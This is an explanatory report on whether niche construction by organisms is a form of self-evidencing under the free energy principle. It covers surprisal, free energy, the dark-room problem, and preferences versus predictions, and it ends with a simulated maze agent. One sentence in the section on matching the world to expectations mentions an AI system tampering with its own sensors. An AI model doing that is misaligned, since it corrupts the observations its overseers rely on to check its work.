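# Niche construction as self-evidencing in organisms, cultures and AI agents

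## Surprise, self-evidencing and niche construction

In biology, niche construction is lasting change that organisms make to the environment they and others live in. For example, beavers dam streams and earthworms rework soil, which changes the conditions for whatever lives there afterwards. Self-evidencing, a term from philosophy and theoretical neuroscience, means acting and perceiving in ways that increase the evidence for one's own model of the world. In 2018, two overlapping groups of researchers connected the two ideas, arguing that an organism that rebuilds its surroundings is, in effect, producing the observations its model predicts. If that holds for organisms, it may also hold for human cultures and for artificial agents that can alter their environments.

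The claim takes its vocabulary from statistics, so the statistical idea comes first.

### Surprisal

*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that an organism could be in an enormous number of states, most of which would kill it. A living rabbit keeps returning to a few situations, namely eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating, so at a random moment it is very probably in one of them.

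Surprisal measures how unusual an observation is under a model. It is minus the natural logarithm of the observation's probability, measured in nats. For example, a human body works best at a core temperature of about 37 °C, and a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C is a sign of danger. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to readings close to 37 °C and 0.1 to all others. A normal reading then has a surprisal of 0.105 nats, and an abnormal one has 2.303. If the model instead assigns 41 °C its own probability of 0.001, that reading has a surprisal of 6.908 nats. An observation with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

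Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) warn in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that the term "surprisal" misleads people. Surprisal measures how atypical a state is for an organism, whether or not the organism feels surprised. If a patient has watched a fever climb all afternoon, a reading of 41 °C will not feel surprising, but its surprisal is just as high. Their own example is a fish out of water, which is in an atypical state for a fish regardless of how the fish perceives it.

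An organism that persists keeps its average surprisal low over its lifetime. Under the model above, a body that produces normal readings nine times in ten has an average surprisal of 0.325 nats. One that spent half its time outside the normal range would average 1.204 nats and would probably not survive long. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) identifies this long-run average with entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states are spread.

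Keeping surprisal low will keep an organism alive only if its model gives high probability to states that really are viable. The fact that living things usually occupy viable states does not show that their models meet this condition. A model that treated 41 °C as normal would assign low surprisal to a deadly fever. Buckley and colleagues list the match between model and viability among the theory's implicit assumptions and suggest that evolution may make it true.

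### Free energy

The generative process is the part of the world that produces an agent's observations, such as the weather, the walls of its burrow and its own body. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how its observations come about, and it also includes the observations the agent prefers. The two can differ a great deal. The agent has its observations and its model, but no direct access to the process.

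That makes surprisal hard to compute. To find the probability of a single observation, an agent would have to add up every hidden state of the world that might have caused it, each weighted by its probability, and for any realistic model the sum is too large. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has the organism work with a substitute. It keeps a best guess Q(s) about the hidden states s and scores that guess against the observation o:

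F = Σ Q(s) ln [ Q(s) / P(o, s) ]

This is the variational free energy. Since P(o, s) equals P(s|o) multiplied by P(o), the logarithm splits in two:

F = D_KL[ Q(s) || P(s|o) ] − ln P(o)

The last term is the surprisal. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess Q(s) is from P(s|o), the conclusion an ideal reasoner would reach from the same model and observation. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal, so F can never be lower than the surprisal.

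In an invented example, an animal lies in a burrow whose entrance is either plugged or open. Its model assigns probability 0.8 to the entrance being plugged. The probability of a cold draught is 0.1 if the entrance is plugged and 0.9 if it is open. The animal then feels a draught, which had a total probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 under the model.

| Stage | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
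|---|---|---|---|
| Draught felt, old belief kept (0.8 plugged) | 0.516 | 1.347 | 1.863 |
| Draught felt, belief revised (0.31 plugged) | 0 | 1.347 | 1.347 |
| Entrance plugged, still air felt, belief revised again (0.97 plugged) | 0 | 0.301 | 0.301 |

Revising its beliefs lowers the animal's free energy from 1.863 to 1.347 but no further, because the draught remains an improbable observation under its model however well the animal explains it. The animal can change the observation itself by plugging the hole.

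The table also shows how lower free energy relates to higher evidence. The evidence for a model is P(o), the probability the model gives to what actually happened. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of P(o), so high evidence means low surprisal. F is never below the surprisal, so a low F guarantees a minimum level of evidence. If F is 0.5, for example, the evidence is at least 0.61. Perception tightens this guarantee but doesn't change the evidence itself, which stayed at 0.26 in the burrow example. Action raised it to 0.74. Learning can also raise the evidence, by changing the model so that it gives more probability to what the agent keeps observing. Claims that organisms "maximise model evidence" often don't distinguish between these three processes, and action is the one that matters for niche construction.

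Active inference is the theory that perception, learning and action all reduce free energy. In this theory, the brain predicts how the limbs would feel if a movement were already under way, and reflexes then move the limbs to cancel the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation. The standard view is instead that the brain computes commands and sends them to the muscles. To choose among future courses of action, an agent needs a further score, expected free energy, in which prior preferences (probabilities assigned in advance to outcomes) serve as goals.

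How much an agent revises a belief, and how much it acts instead, depends on the belief's precision, which is the confidence attached to it. In the simplest cases precision is the inverse of variance. Suppose a nurse believes that a patient's temperature is 37 °C, with a variance of 0.25 and so a precision of 4, and a thermometer reads 39 °C. If the thermometer is poor, with a precision of 1, the best estimate is the precision-weighted average of the two, 37.4 °C. If it is good, with a precision of 16, the best estimate is 38.6 °C. The more precise the prior belief, the less new evidence changes it. An agent whose belief is too precise for any evidence to shift can bring its observations into line with that belief only by changing what it observes.

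Buckley and colleagues point out that free energy is not a physical quantity that can be measured directly, because its value depends on interpreting the variables in a brain as standing for probabilities. So the claim that a worm minimises free energy depends on a choice of model for the worm.

### Self-evidencing

The term "self-evidencing" goes back to the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who in 1965 used it for an explanation when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence available for it. Jakob Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain*, gives the example of a footprint in the snow outside a window. The best explanation of the footprint is a burglar, and the footprint is in turn the evidence for the burglar. This kind of circularity is harmless and common in ordinary reasoning.

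This reasoning fails in one situation, when the evidence itself is in doubt. Suppose someone suggests that hoaxers made the footprint. However well the footprint supported the belief in a burglar, we can't use that belief to rule out a hoax, because it depends on the footprint being genuine. We need independent evidence to rule out a hoax.

Hohwy then applies the idea to brains. A brain holds a model whose hypotheses explain its sensory input, and to the extent that they succeed, the input becomes evidence for the model. He also treats the agent itself as the model, so that successful prediction counts as evidence that the agent exists. Friston had already done this in a 2010 paper that Hohwy quotes, which says that if one regards the agent as a model of its world, then "minimizing surprise is the same as maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence". Unless the agent is regarded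 as a model, the evidence supports only a set of hypotheses, not the existence of a creature.

Self-evidencing can involve action. In Hohwy's example, a person who suspects a burglar walks to the window to look for footprints in the snow. Looking does not affect whether there are any prints. Niche construction goes further, because the organism changes what there is to find.

In a later paper, *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy widens the term to cover any self-organising system, conscious or not. Such systems act to stay in the states they should occupy according to their model. He says that self-evidencing is not a law of nature and that real systems may or may not conform to it, and he notes a continuing debate over the scope of the free energy principle. An account of niche construction needs this wide sense because much of the construction in the biological literature is the work of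 earthworms, yeast and plants, which are not usually thought to form hypotheses.

### Niche construction

Biologists long treated the environment as something that happens to organisms. Levins and Lewontin, in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, describe the assumption: the environment changes through geological, meteorological and cosmological events that follow their own laws, and even where it consists of other species, their histories count as independent of the species under study. Richard Lewontin, a biologist at Harvard, had put the same view into a pair of equations in 1983, which Fromhage (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reproduces:

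dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(E)

In the equations dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E), change in the organism (O) depends on both the organism and its environment (E), while change in the environment depends on the environment alone. Lewontin objected to the second equation because organisms alter their surroundings. He argued that it should be dE/dt = g(O, E), which means neither history can be worked out without the other. The functions f and g are unspecified, so the equations show what depends on what but can't be used to make predictions on their own. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021) call them a heuristic and develop them into a model in which a population moves on two landscapes at once, each a function of both phenotype (the organism's observable traits) and environment.

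*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) reports that most readers at the time took Lewontin's essays as part of his campaign against adaptationism, the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation. The paper credits John Odling-Smee, a biologist at Oxford, with coining the term "niche construction" in 1988 and first arguing that it was an evolutionary process in its own right. He also introduced ecological inheritance, the passing on of a modified environment to later generations. In *Niche construction* (1996), Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman collected examples of the parts of their own world that organisms build, such as webs, burrows, dams and provisioned nurseries for the young. Their 2003 book, *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution*, ranked the process second only to natural selection. Manning and Godfray (2004) wrote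 "Bold claims indeed" in *Niche Markets*, their review of the book. Biologists still disagree over whether the claims call for any change in evolutionary theory. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) set out the dispute in a paper by one advocate and several sceptics.

Earthworms are the oldest example of niche construction, since Darwin wrote a book about them. *Is Another kind of Biologization Possible?* describes worms as rather badly suited to topsoil because their skin has to stay warm and moist. Their burrowing and feeding produce vegetable mould, which makes the soil more hospitable to them. Young worms inherit this soil along with their genes, and it suits their skin better than the ground their ancestors started with.

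A beaver dam favours genes that make beavers better at building dams. Laland and colleagues stress that it also alters selection on traits unrelated to building, such as social behaviour and vulnerability to disease, because beavers now live together beside a pond. The pond can outlast the beavers that made it, so the altered selection also affects animals that did not build the dam.

Researchers define niche construction broadly enough to include an organism moving to a place with new conditions, although lasting changes to a place matter most for the comparison with self-evidencing. They have proposed tests to limit the concept. The organism must significantly modify environmental conditions, and the modification must change the selection pressures on some organism. To show that evolution has followed, researchers must also show that the modification caused a response in at least one population.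 Laland and colleagues concede that many well-known nests and burrows have not yet passed this last test. The evidence is better for yeast, which modifies the fruit it lives on in a way that attracts fruit flies, and the flies help it to spread.

Theorists now distinguish two kinds of niche construction that are easily confused. Selective niche construction changes selection pressures, and so changes which inherited traits help organisms survive and reproduce. Developmental niche construction changes the conditions in which an individual grows and learns. For example, a mother rat that licks her pups stimulates the development of their nervous systems, whether or not this alters which genes spread.

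Stotz (2017), in *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction*, traces the idea of a developmental niche to the psychobiologists West and King, who called it the "ontogenetic niche" at about the time that Odling-Smee coined "niche construction". Her best example shows the difference between selective and developmental niches without involving any construction. Some waterfleas grow a spiked helmet when predatory fly larvae are nearby, which improves their chances of survival. The larvae are the source of selection, but the flea's development responds to chemicals that the larvae release. Offspring of exposed parents may grow the helmet even where there are no larvae for it to protect them from.

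Constant and colleagues cite Stotz but describe the developmental niche as a "temporal subset" of the selective one. Stotz denies that it is a subset, and the waterflea example supports her, because a cue can direct growth without itself exerting selection. The distinction matters for the comparison with self-evidencing because free energy, as the burrow example used it, concerns what one agent observes and expects during its life, which is close to growth and learning. Bruineberg and colleagues accordingly consider only developmental niche construction, and say they are concerned with how well an agent fares in its environment, not directly with its reproductive success. Extending the account to selection requires a further argument.

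### The claim that joins them

In April 2018 Axel Constant, Maxwell Ramstead, Samuel Veissière, John Campbell and Karl Friston argued that natural selection retains organisms whose built-in expectations suit the conditions they live in. Those expectations govern action, since an organism acts so as to observe what its model makes probable. If its actions leave lasting marks, the marks will therefore tend, "on average and over time", to agree with the expectations, and the changed environment will tend to suit the organism and its descendants. Niche construction would then differ from a flood or a volcanic eruption, which also changes the conditions of life but does not tend to change them in any creature's favour.

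Bruineberg, Rietveld, Thomas Parr, Leendert van Maanen and Friston reached a similar position in a paper published that October, supported by simulations. They describe a range of cases, from an agent that learns to fit an environment it cannot change to a rigid agent that changes its environment instead. The latter is niche construction, which they describe as "making the world conform to one's expectations". Most real cases lie somewhere between.

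By-products are difficult to explain as self-evidencing. Seabird droppings have turned island shrub into lush grassland, and it is hard to see which of the birds' expectations the grass fulfils. Biologists still count this as niche construction, so either the claim that niche construction is self-evidencing covers only part of what they mean by the term, or "expectation" has to be defined very broadly. Constant and colleagues use the broader definition and argue that by-products, too, can contribute to the fit between an organism and its surroundings.

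This report examines the claim that niche construction is self-evidencing carried out on the world. On this view, an organism makes lasting changes that bring about what its model predicts, and so adds to the evidence for that model. Constant and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a framework that could so far only generate predictions, and wrote that much work remained to show that it was valid.

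## What it means to make the world match an expectation

A woman rents a room on a busy street, expecting quiet evenings, but hears traffic all night. She can revise her expectation and get used to the noise, move elsewhere, wear earplugs, or soundproof the room. In each case, she ends up hearing what her model predicts. Only soundproofing makes a lasting change to the generative process, the part of the world that produces what she hears. Her guests also hear less traffic, and the next tenant gets a quiet room without doing anything.

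An act therefore counts as niche construction if it changes the generative process, the change outlasts the act, and other occupants of the place would also encounter it. A new tenant a month later would still have the thick glass, but not the woman's earplugs, new address or revised expectation.

The generative process includes the agent's body, and so her ears and whatever she puts in them. Strictly speaking, then, earplugs do change the process, but only the last few centimetres of it, for her alone and while she wears them. An AI system that tampers with its own sensors does something similar, which is different from niche construction.

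### Showers, thermostats, warm air and moving house

Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a man in a shower that is too hot. He knows exactly what he is feeling, but a scalding shower is improbable under his model, so he adjusts the tap. The water becomes cooler for anyone who steps in, so he has changed the generative process. But the change ends when he turns off the water. A plumber who lowered the boiler's maximum temperature would meet the criterion, because that would change everyone's showers for years.

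A thermostat may warm a room for everybody in it for decades, but each burst of heat leaks away within hours and the thermostat has to trigger another. The heating system lasts, so the householder who installed it meets the criterion, but its daily running does not.

A thermostat also differs from insulation in that it corrects the temperature after it has drifted, while insulation prevents much of the drift. *Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), a short note on the limits of prediction-based theories of the brain, cites the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, who thought error-controlled regulation primitive and inferior and suggested that pre-emptive control evolves to overcome its limits. Klein gives the example of an approaching lion, where an answer that comes only in the long run is no good. Much niche construction looks pre-emptive in this way, as when a burrow limits how cold an animal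 can get before the animal starts to cool.

A person warms the layer of air around their body without trying. The warm air alters what the skin feels, but it moves with the body and disperses when the person leaves, so it doesn't last long enough to meet the criterion. The lack of a plan doesn't rule it out, since earthworms don't plan the changes they make to soil, and those changes clearly meet the criterion.

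Habitat choice is the hardest case for this criterion, which requires that the place itself be different afterwards. Someone who is too hot can sweat, which changes the body, or move into the shade, which changes which part of the world they sample. Likewise, a mouse that keeps under cover avoids the places where a hawk could see it but leaves those places as they were. If the mouse digs a burrow, it changes the ground for whatever animal uses the hole next. Biologists who count relocation as niche construction use the term more broadly than this criterion allows. They have a good reason, because a population that moves exposes itself to new selection pressures.

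### Scoring a course of action

The criterion sorts acts after the fact. An agent still has to choose among them beforehand, and variational free energy can't help it to choose, because it scores beliefs against observations that have already arrived. Expected free energy scores a policy, meaning a sequence of actions, by the observations the agent predicts it would lead to. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, trace its introduction to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. For a policy π at one future moment, it is

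G(π) = D_KL[ Q(o|π) || P(o) ] + E[ H[ P(o|s) ] ]

Q(o|π) is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts if it follows the policy, and P(o) is its prior preference. The divergence between them is the risk, and H is entropy. The last term, the ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the hidden state s, averaged over the states it expects to be in. The agent adds up the scores for successive moments and chooses each policy with probability proportional to e^−G, so it usually takes the policy with the lowest score.

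Suppose the woman's preference is P(quiet) = 0.9, and she predicts that one evening in five will be quiet if she stays put. The risk of staying is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36 nats

If soundproofing would make four evenings in five quiet, its risk is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04 nats

The ambiguity is 0.50 nats for both options, because an evening that is quiet one time in five is as uncertain as one that is quiet four times in five. The totals are 0.54 nats for soundproofing and 1.86 for the alternative. With only these two options, she would soundproof with probability 0.79.

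Now suppose that she has no preference of her own and takes her prior from the room. After enough evenings it settles at 0.2, the true frequency. The risk in nats then looks very different:

| P(quiet) | Staying put (Q = 0.2) | Soundproofing (Q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, a preference for quiet | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, no preference either way | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2, learned from the room | 0 | 0.83 |

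Staying now carries no penalty and soundproofing carries a penalty of 0.83, because a quiet room would not match what she has come to expect. The room and her predictions about it are the same in every row and only her preference differs, so the drive to remodel comes from the preference.

Expected free energy does not, however, distinguish soundproofing from other ways of getting quiet. If earplugs give her quiet nine evenings in ten, the predicted distribution matches the preferred one exactly, so the risk is zero, lower than for soundproofing. The formula includes what she will observe and how uncertain it is, but not whether the quiet comes from the wall or from earplugs. Showing that agents minimise expected free energy therefore does not show that they will build. To choose soundproofing, she would need further preferences that count against earplugs, such as a preference for comfort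 or for hearing the doorbell.

How far ahead she looks also matters. Suppose the building work takes ten noisy evenings, each with a risk of 2.30 nats, against 1.36 for an evening in the room as it is. On risk alone, soundproofing is then better than leaving the room alone only if she looks at least 18 evenings ahead. A tenant with the same preference but a two-week lease would leave the walls as they are.

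### The dark-room problem

An agent that wanted only predictable observations could find a dark, silent room and stay there, which would be easier than building anything. The mathematician David Mumford made a similar point in 1992 when he compared a brain that predicted the world perfectly to Nirvana. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, points out that Mumford meant this as an observation, not an objection. It became an objection once theorists proposed that minimising prediction error explains motivation as well as perception. In *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015), Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to the theory, asked whether such a creature would be unable to explore and end up in a corner where its predictions of darkness, silence and no food all came true.

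*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the dispute as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, with Friston as the physicist. Friston answers the objection by arguing that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as on the room. A dark room is surprising for a human because, as he has written, "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". Each hour there therefore has a high surprisal for a person, however monotonous it is. Bruineberg and colleagues agree, and add that a bat might feel quite at home there.

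In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) accept that adding the right prediction gets the agent out of the dark room. Hunger alone would not, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut and forecasting that he will get hungrier and then die. Hunger drives the agent out only if it predicts that it will not be hungry. But Sun and Firestone object that theorists can account for any behaviour at all if they may add a prediction whenever they need one. On that approach, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

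Sun and Firestone compare this with a dispute of the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behaviour. When Noam Chomsky listed things that people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves, Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or empty. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to self-prediction.

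The charge applies to niche construction too. If the only evidence that beavers expect still water is that they build dams, then "they build dams because they expect still water" is circular, like Hohwy's footprint, and can't rule out any rival account of the dam. The explanation would no longer be circular if a researcher estimated the expectation in one setting and used it to predict choices in another. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) say in *Controlled Optimism* that their theory allows this. They argue that once a theorist has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, including how the organism settles conflicts between what it believes and what it wants. This answers the charge of emptiness only if the theorist fixes the initial expectations before looking at the behaviour.

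Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on exploration instead. An agent that minimises free energy over a long future has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it leaves the dark room to learn, even if its prediction error rises for a while. The woman's choice of room shows that the formula does have this consequence. Suppose she has no preference between quiet and noise. Her own noisy room and a room that she knows to be always silent then each score 0.69 in total. A room she has never entered, which she thinks equally likely to be always silent or always noisy, scores zero, the lowest of the three, so she goes to look. Once she knows the answer, that room scores 0.69 too, and she has no reason to prefer any of them. Curiosity gets her out of the dark room only while she has something left to learn.

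Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoaster riding and poetry reading in detail. They treat the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself. Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that people also replay favourite songs, from which they learn nothing new, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-postponed trip with no future in which to use the information. They also ask whether minds are supposed to minimise expected free energy over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and the 18-evening calculation is a small example of why that question needs an answer.

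Their reply includes a thought experiment called the "Homeostatic Room", in which the dark room is fitted with an intravenous drip of exactly the right composition, a thermostat, and whatever else the body needs. The room would keep every bodily variable where it should be, yet it seems unlikely that anyone would stay. By the criterion above, whoever built it would have constructed a niche, and a nearly perfect one if prior preferences covered only temperature, hydration and blood sugar. To explain why people would leave, prior preferences have to extend to things like friends and hikes, and an account based on keeping the body within viable limits doesn't explain those preferences by itself.

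In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims separates three worries that people run together, which are whether the theory has empirical content, whether it can specify which surroundings an organism will seek, and whether it can account for exploration. The third has the best answer so far, in the information-seeking part of expected free energy. Niche construction depends on the second, which is always answered with a list of prior preferences, so the explanation depends on where those preferences come from.

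### From frequent state to goal

The argument that organisms are self-evidencing is meant to derive their preferences solely from the fact that they persist. The steps below lay out the argument and extend it to niche construction.

1. An organism that stays alive occupies a narrow range of states and keeps returning to them.
2. A probability distribution that records how often it observes each state will give those states a high probability and a low surprisal.
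3. The organism embodies that distribution as its own generative model, so it expects its usual states.
4. It perceives and acts so as to reduce free energy, which keeps its surprisal in check.
5. While its model stays fixed, it can lower its surprisal only by acting.
6. Its expectations therefore work as goals.
7. Some of its actions change its surroundings lastingly, and those surroundings then go on supplying the observations it expects.

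Nobody disputes that organisms return to a few states, but whether brains work by reducing free energy is an empirical question. Klein (2020) doubts that the simplest version of this process would be fast enough. If you open your front door and see an elephant, and the only signal your brain passes upward is "wrong", it will need many guesses to arrive at "elephant". A signal detailed enough to identify the elephant in one round takes up as much capacity as sending the whole picture, so the prediction saves no capacity.

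The philosophical weight falls on the passage from a frequent state to an expectation, and from an expectation to a goal.

An expected state can mean a frequent one. Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge moving from a descriptive statement, that adaptive agents occupy a characteristic range of states, to a normative one, that occupying this range is sufficient for being adaptive. They can do this because they start with an agent that is already adaptive. For organisms in general, what is common is not always what is good for them. The woman on the busy street spends most of her evenings in noise. In species where a few males father most of the young, the typical male never mates, and nobody takes that to be his goal. Klein objects similarly that, in evolution, existing is different from being well adapted. Natural selection, he argues, needs some existing organisms to be better adapted than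 others, and an animal made sterile by a changed environment goes on existing. He concludes that the free energy principle may escape the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

So the distribution that yields goals has to come from what suited the organism's ancestors, or from some other source that picks out the good states, rather than from a plain record of what has happened to the organism itself. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe active inference as minimising the deviation of beliefs and policies from "given reference models", so the mathematics begins only once a reference is in place.

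An expectation works as a goal when someone changes the world to match it instead of revising it. Suppose a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking when she isn't. Sun and Firestone observe that she could remove the mismatch by getting a glass of water or by predicting that she will not drink after all, and that changing the prediction may well be easier. The usual explanation for why she gets the water is precision. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some predictions, such as those about blood sugar, have high innate precision and so resist revision even during a famine. Others gain or lose precision through habit, social learning and success. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily outrank the bodily ones. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics discovers otherwise, she revises the expectation, and what had worked as a goal becomes a belief.

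Klein finds a dilemma in the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. A prediction can drive action only if evidence cannot change it, because otherwise the person would revise the prediction instead of acting. But people who learn that the water is contaminated immediately stop predicting that they will drink it. The prediction could instead be "I drink when I am thirsty, unless the water is unsafe". Sun and Firestone add fasts and hunger strikes to the exceptions, and doubt that anyone is born with an exception for fasting. They say that with enough exceptions, the prediction merely describes what the person does without explaining it.

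Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, grant that the principle could unify cognitive science with the wider natural sciences, but think it would leave key elements of cognition and behaviour unexplained. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, disagrees. He argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape predictions, some of which are positioned to bring about actions. He thinks that using one construct for both belief and desire gives a richer picture of choice, because the same state can act more like a belief or more like a desire.

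Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides are often discussing different theories. In one, which they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent stubbornly predicts good outcomes and acts to remove the resulting errors. Klein's dilemma applies to this theory, which also requires the agent to misrepresent its surroundings systematically, since a hungry animal must go on predicting a full stomach. The other theory uses expected free energy, and its model keeps preferred outcomes separate from beliefs about how the world works. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an entirely blue world. It explores, learns that everything is blue, and still prefers red. Philosophers since Hume have used the word "desire" for a state that guides action and persists when the agent learns that the world doesn't match it.

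The woman in the noisy room has this structure. She holds two numbers about the same room, a prediction of 0.2 and a preference of 0.9, and her calculation works only if the evidence that set the prediction doesn't change the preference. She also needs accurate beliefs about how thick glass affects noise. An agent that never revised any of its expectations in response to evidence could not soundproof a room, because it would already believe the room was quiet.

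Some modellers have tried to let the preferences learn too. Junker and colleagues discuss work from 2021 by Sajid and others, in which an agent updates its preferences by the same rule as its beliefs, so it comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. In Junker and colleagues' example, the agent visits an Italian village with a single restaurant, happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, notices this, orders it more, and concludes that it likes spaghetti. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to seek out the obstacles. The bottom row of the table above is the same kind of case. The learned prior made the noisy room suit the woman best, so she had no reason to build anything.

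Clark's unification holds only as a choice of notation. Anyone can turn a scale of values into a probability distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The woman's 0.9 then means that she values quiet 2.2 units more than noise. Bruineberg and colleagues define the relevant term in their glossary as the logarithm of "prior preference over outcomes or utility". But if a desire responds to different evidence than a belief does, writing it as a probability does not make it a belief. Junker and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, and it changes how to read the claim that niche construction is self-evidencing, because a soundproofed room supplies evidence for a model that already contains the preference for quiet.

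### The crooked scientist

Jelle Bruineberg and the philosophers Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld describe an agent with preferences as a crooked scientist. A rigorous scientist probes the world, observes the result and infers how things stand, but a crooked one expects the world to behave in a certain way and changes it to ensure that it does. The three say that without preferences, free energy reaches its minimum when the agent has worked out the hidden structure of the world, whereas with preferences it does so when the agent has acted to bring about the states it prefers and its observations come from those states.

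The comparison can mislead because "crooked" suggests fraud. A scientist who invents readings or bends the instrument's needle resembles the woman with earplugs. Soundproofing is more like rearranging the laboratory until the predicted effect really occurs. The readings are then genuine, but they don't show that the scientist was right about the world beforehand, just as a quiet room is no evidence that the street is calm. A crooked scientist therefore has to keep an honest record of how the world responds to interventions, separate from the list of results to aim for. Bruineberg and colleagues tie an agent's ability to regulate its niche to the quality of its model of that niche, so an agent that falsified its honest record as well would soon lose the ability to bring anything about.

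People sometimes seem to make the world match an expectation even when they do not want the result. For example, a man who joins an office expecting his new colleagues to reject him may behave coldly towards them, so they avoid him, as he expected.

Suppose that coldness would lead to rejection with a probability of 0.8 and warmth with a probability of 0.3. If the theory treated his 0.9 expectation of rejection as a preference, coldness would have a risk of 0.04 and warmth a risk of 1.03, so he would be cold in order to be rejected. If he instead prefers acceptance at 0.9, warmth has the lower risk, 0.15 against 1.36, and he would be warm. More likely, he prefers acceptance but mistakenly believes that his colleagues will reject him with a probability of 0.9 whatever he does. Warmth and coldness then both have a risk of 1.76. Because he sees nothing to gain from warmth, a slight wish to avoid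 embarrassment is enough to make him cold, and he never finds out that warmth would probably have worked.

Sun and Firestone generalise the difficulty. Someone going out for the night predicts that she will drink too much. If predictions drove actions, hers would make her drink more, and friends who heard it would encourage her. Instead, people bring less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. Likewise, an investor who anticipates a crash does not try to cause one. A theory that treats preferences as separate from predictions can explain this. She predicts heavy drinking under the policy of going out as usual, but that outcome is far from what she prefers, so she looks for another policy.

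How a person would react to the opposite outcome often shows whether they were protecting a prediction or pursuing a goal. The man in the office was protecting a prediction, because he would be relieved if his colleagues liked him. The woman with the soundproofed room would not be relieved to hear traffic again, so she was pursuing a goal.

People often build things to prevent what they predict. For example, people who predict a flood may build a levee, which counts as niche construction because it lasts and protects their neighbours. If it works, the flood they predicted never reaches their houses. The levee makes the world match their preference for dry houses, so the claim that niche construction brings about what an organism expects is true of the levee only if "expects" means "prefers".

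## A simulated agent that wears a path through its maze

People can change places without meaning to. Commuters who cut across the corner of a park flatten the grass a little, which makes the corner easier to cross, so more of them cross it until they have worn a desire path. In his doctoral thesis, *Anticipating Affordances*, Bruineberg (2018) gives the Dutch word for it, *olifantenpad*, or elephants' path. He calls making such a path unintentional niche construction because the path is a by-product of people hurrying to work, whereas workers who set out to build a trail do so intentionally.

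Bruineberg and colleagues simulated an agent making a desire path. Of the work in the 2018 papers, their simulation comes closest to testing the claim that an agent improves its fit with the world by reshaping it.

### The maze

The agent moves on a grid of 8 × 8 squares. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its target is in the top left. Each square is open or closed. The agent prefers to reach the target without stepping on closed squares, but it can step on them, which makes a new path possible. At each move it goes up, down, left or right, or stays where it is, and a trial lasts 16 moves. The agent always knows which square it is on, but it can see whether a square is open or closed only when it is on that square.

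Because the agent plans only one move ahead, it needs a way to judge whether a single step is worth taking. The program calculates how probability would spread from the agent's starting point and from the target through the squares that the agent believes to be open. The agent prefers squares where the two spreads overlap. A square that the agent is unlikely to reach scores 32 units worse on a logarithmic scale than one within reach, so the agent almost never aims for it. The program repeats the calculation after every move, as the agent's beliefs change. Bruineberg and colleagues call the form of these preferences "somewhat arbitrary" and say that the details don't matter much.

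The agent chooses moves by expected free energy, which includes ambiguity, so it also explores. In the run the paper describes trial by trial, the agent knows nothing at first and heads straight for the target, then looks around nearby. In the second trial it avoids the squares it has found to be closed. By the third it has found the shortest open route, which it follows from the fourth trial on.

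### Two sets of counts

The agent and the maze both change by counting. For each square, the agent keeps one count for "open" and one for "closed", and its belief that the square is open is the open count divided by the total. Each observation adds 1 to the matching count. The maze also has two counts for each square, and these set the actual probability that a visitor will find the square open. When the agent steps on a square, the program adds 1 to the maze's open count, whatever the agent saw there. With the open count written first, the rules are:

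agent's counts ← agent's counts + (1, 0) if it sees "open", or + (0, 1) if it sees "closed"
maze's counts ← maze's counts + (1, 0)

This likeness is why Bruineberg and colleagues also speak of the environment learning about the agent.

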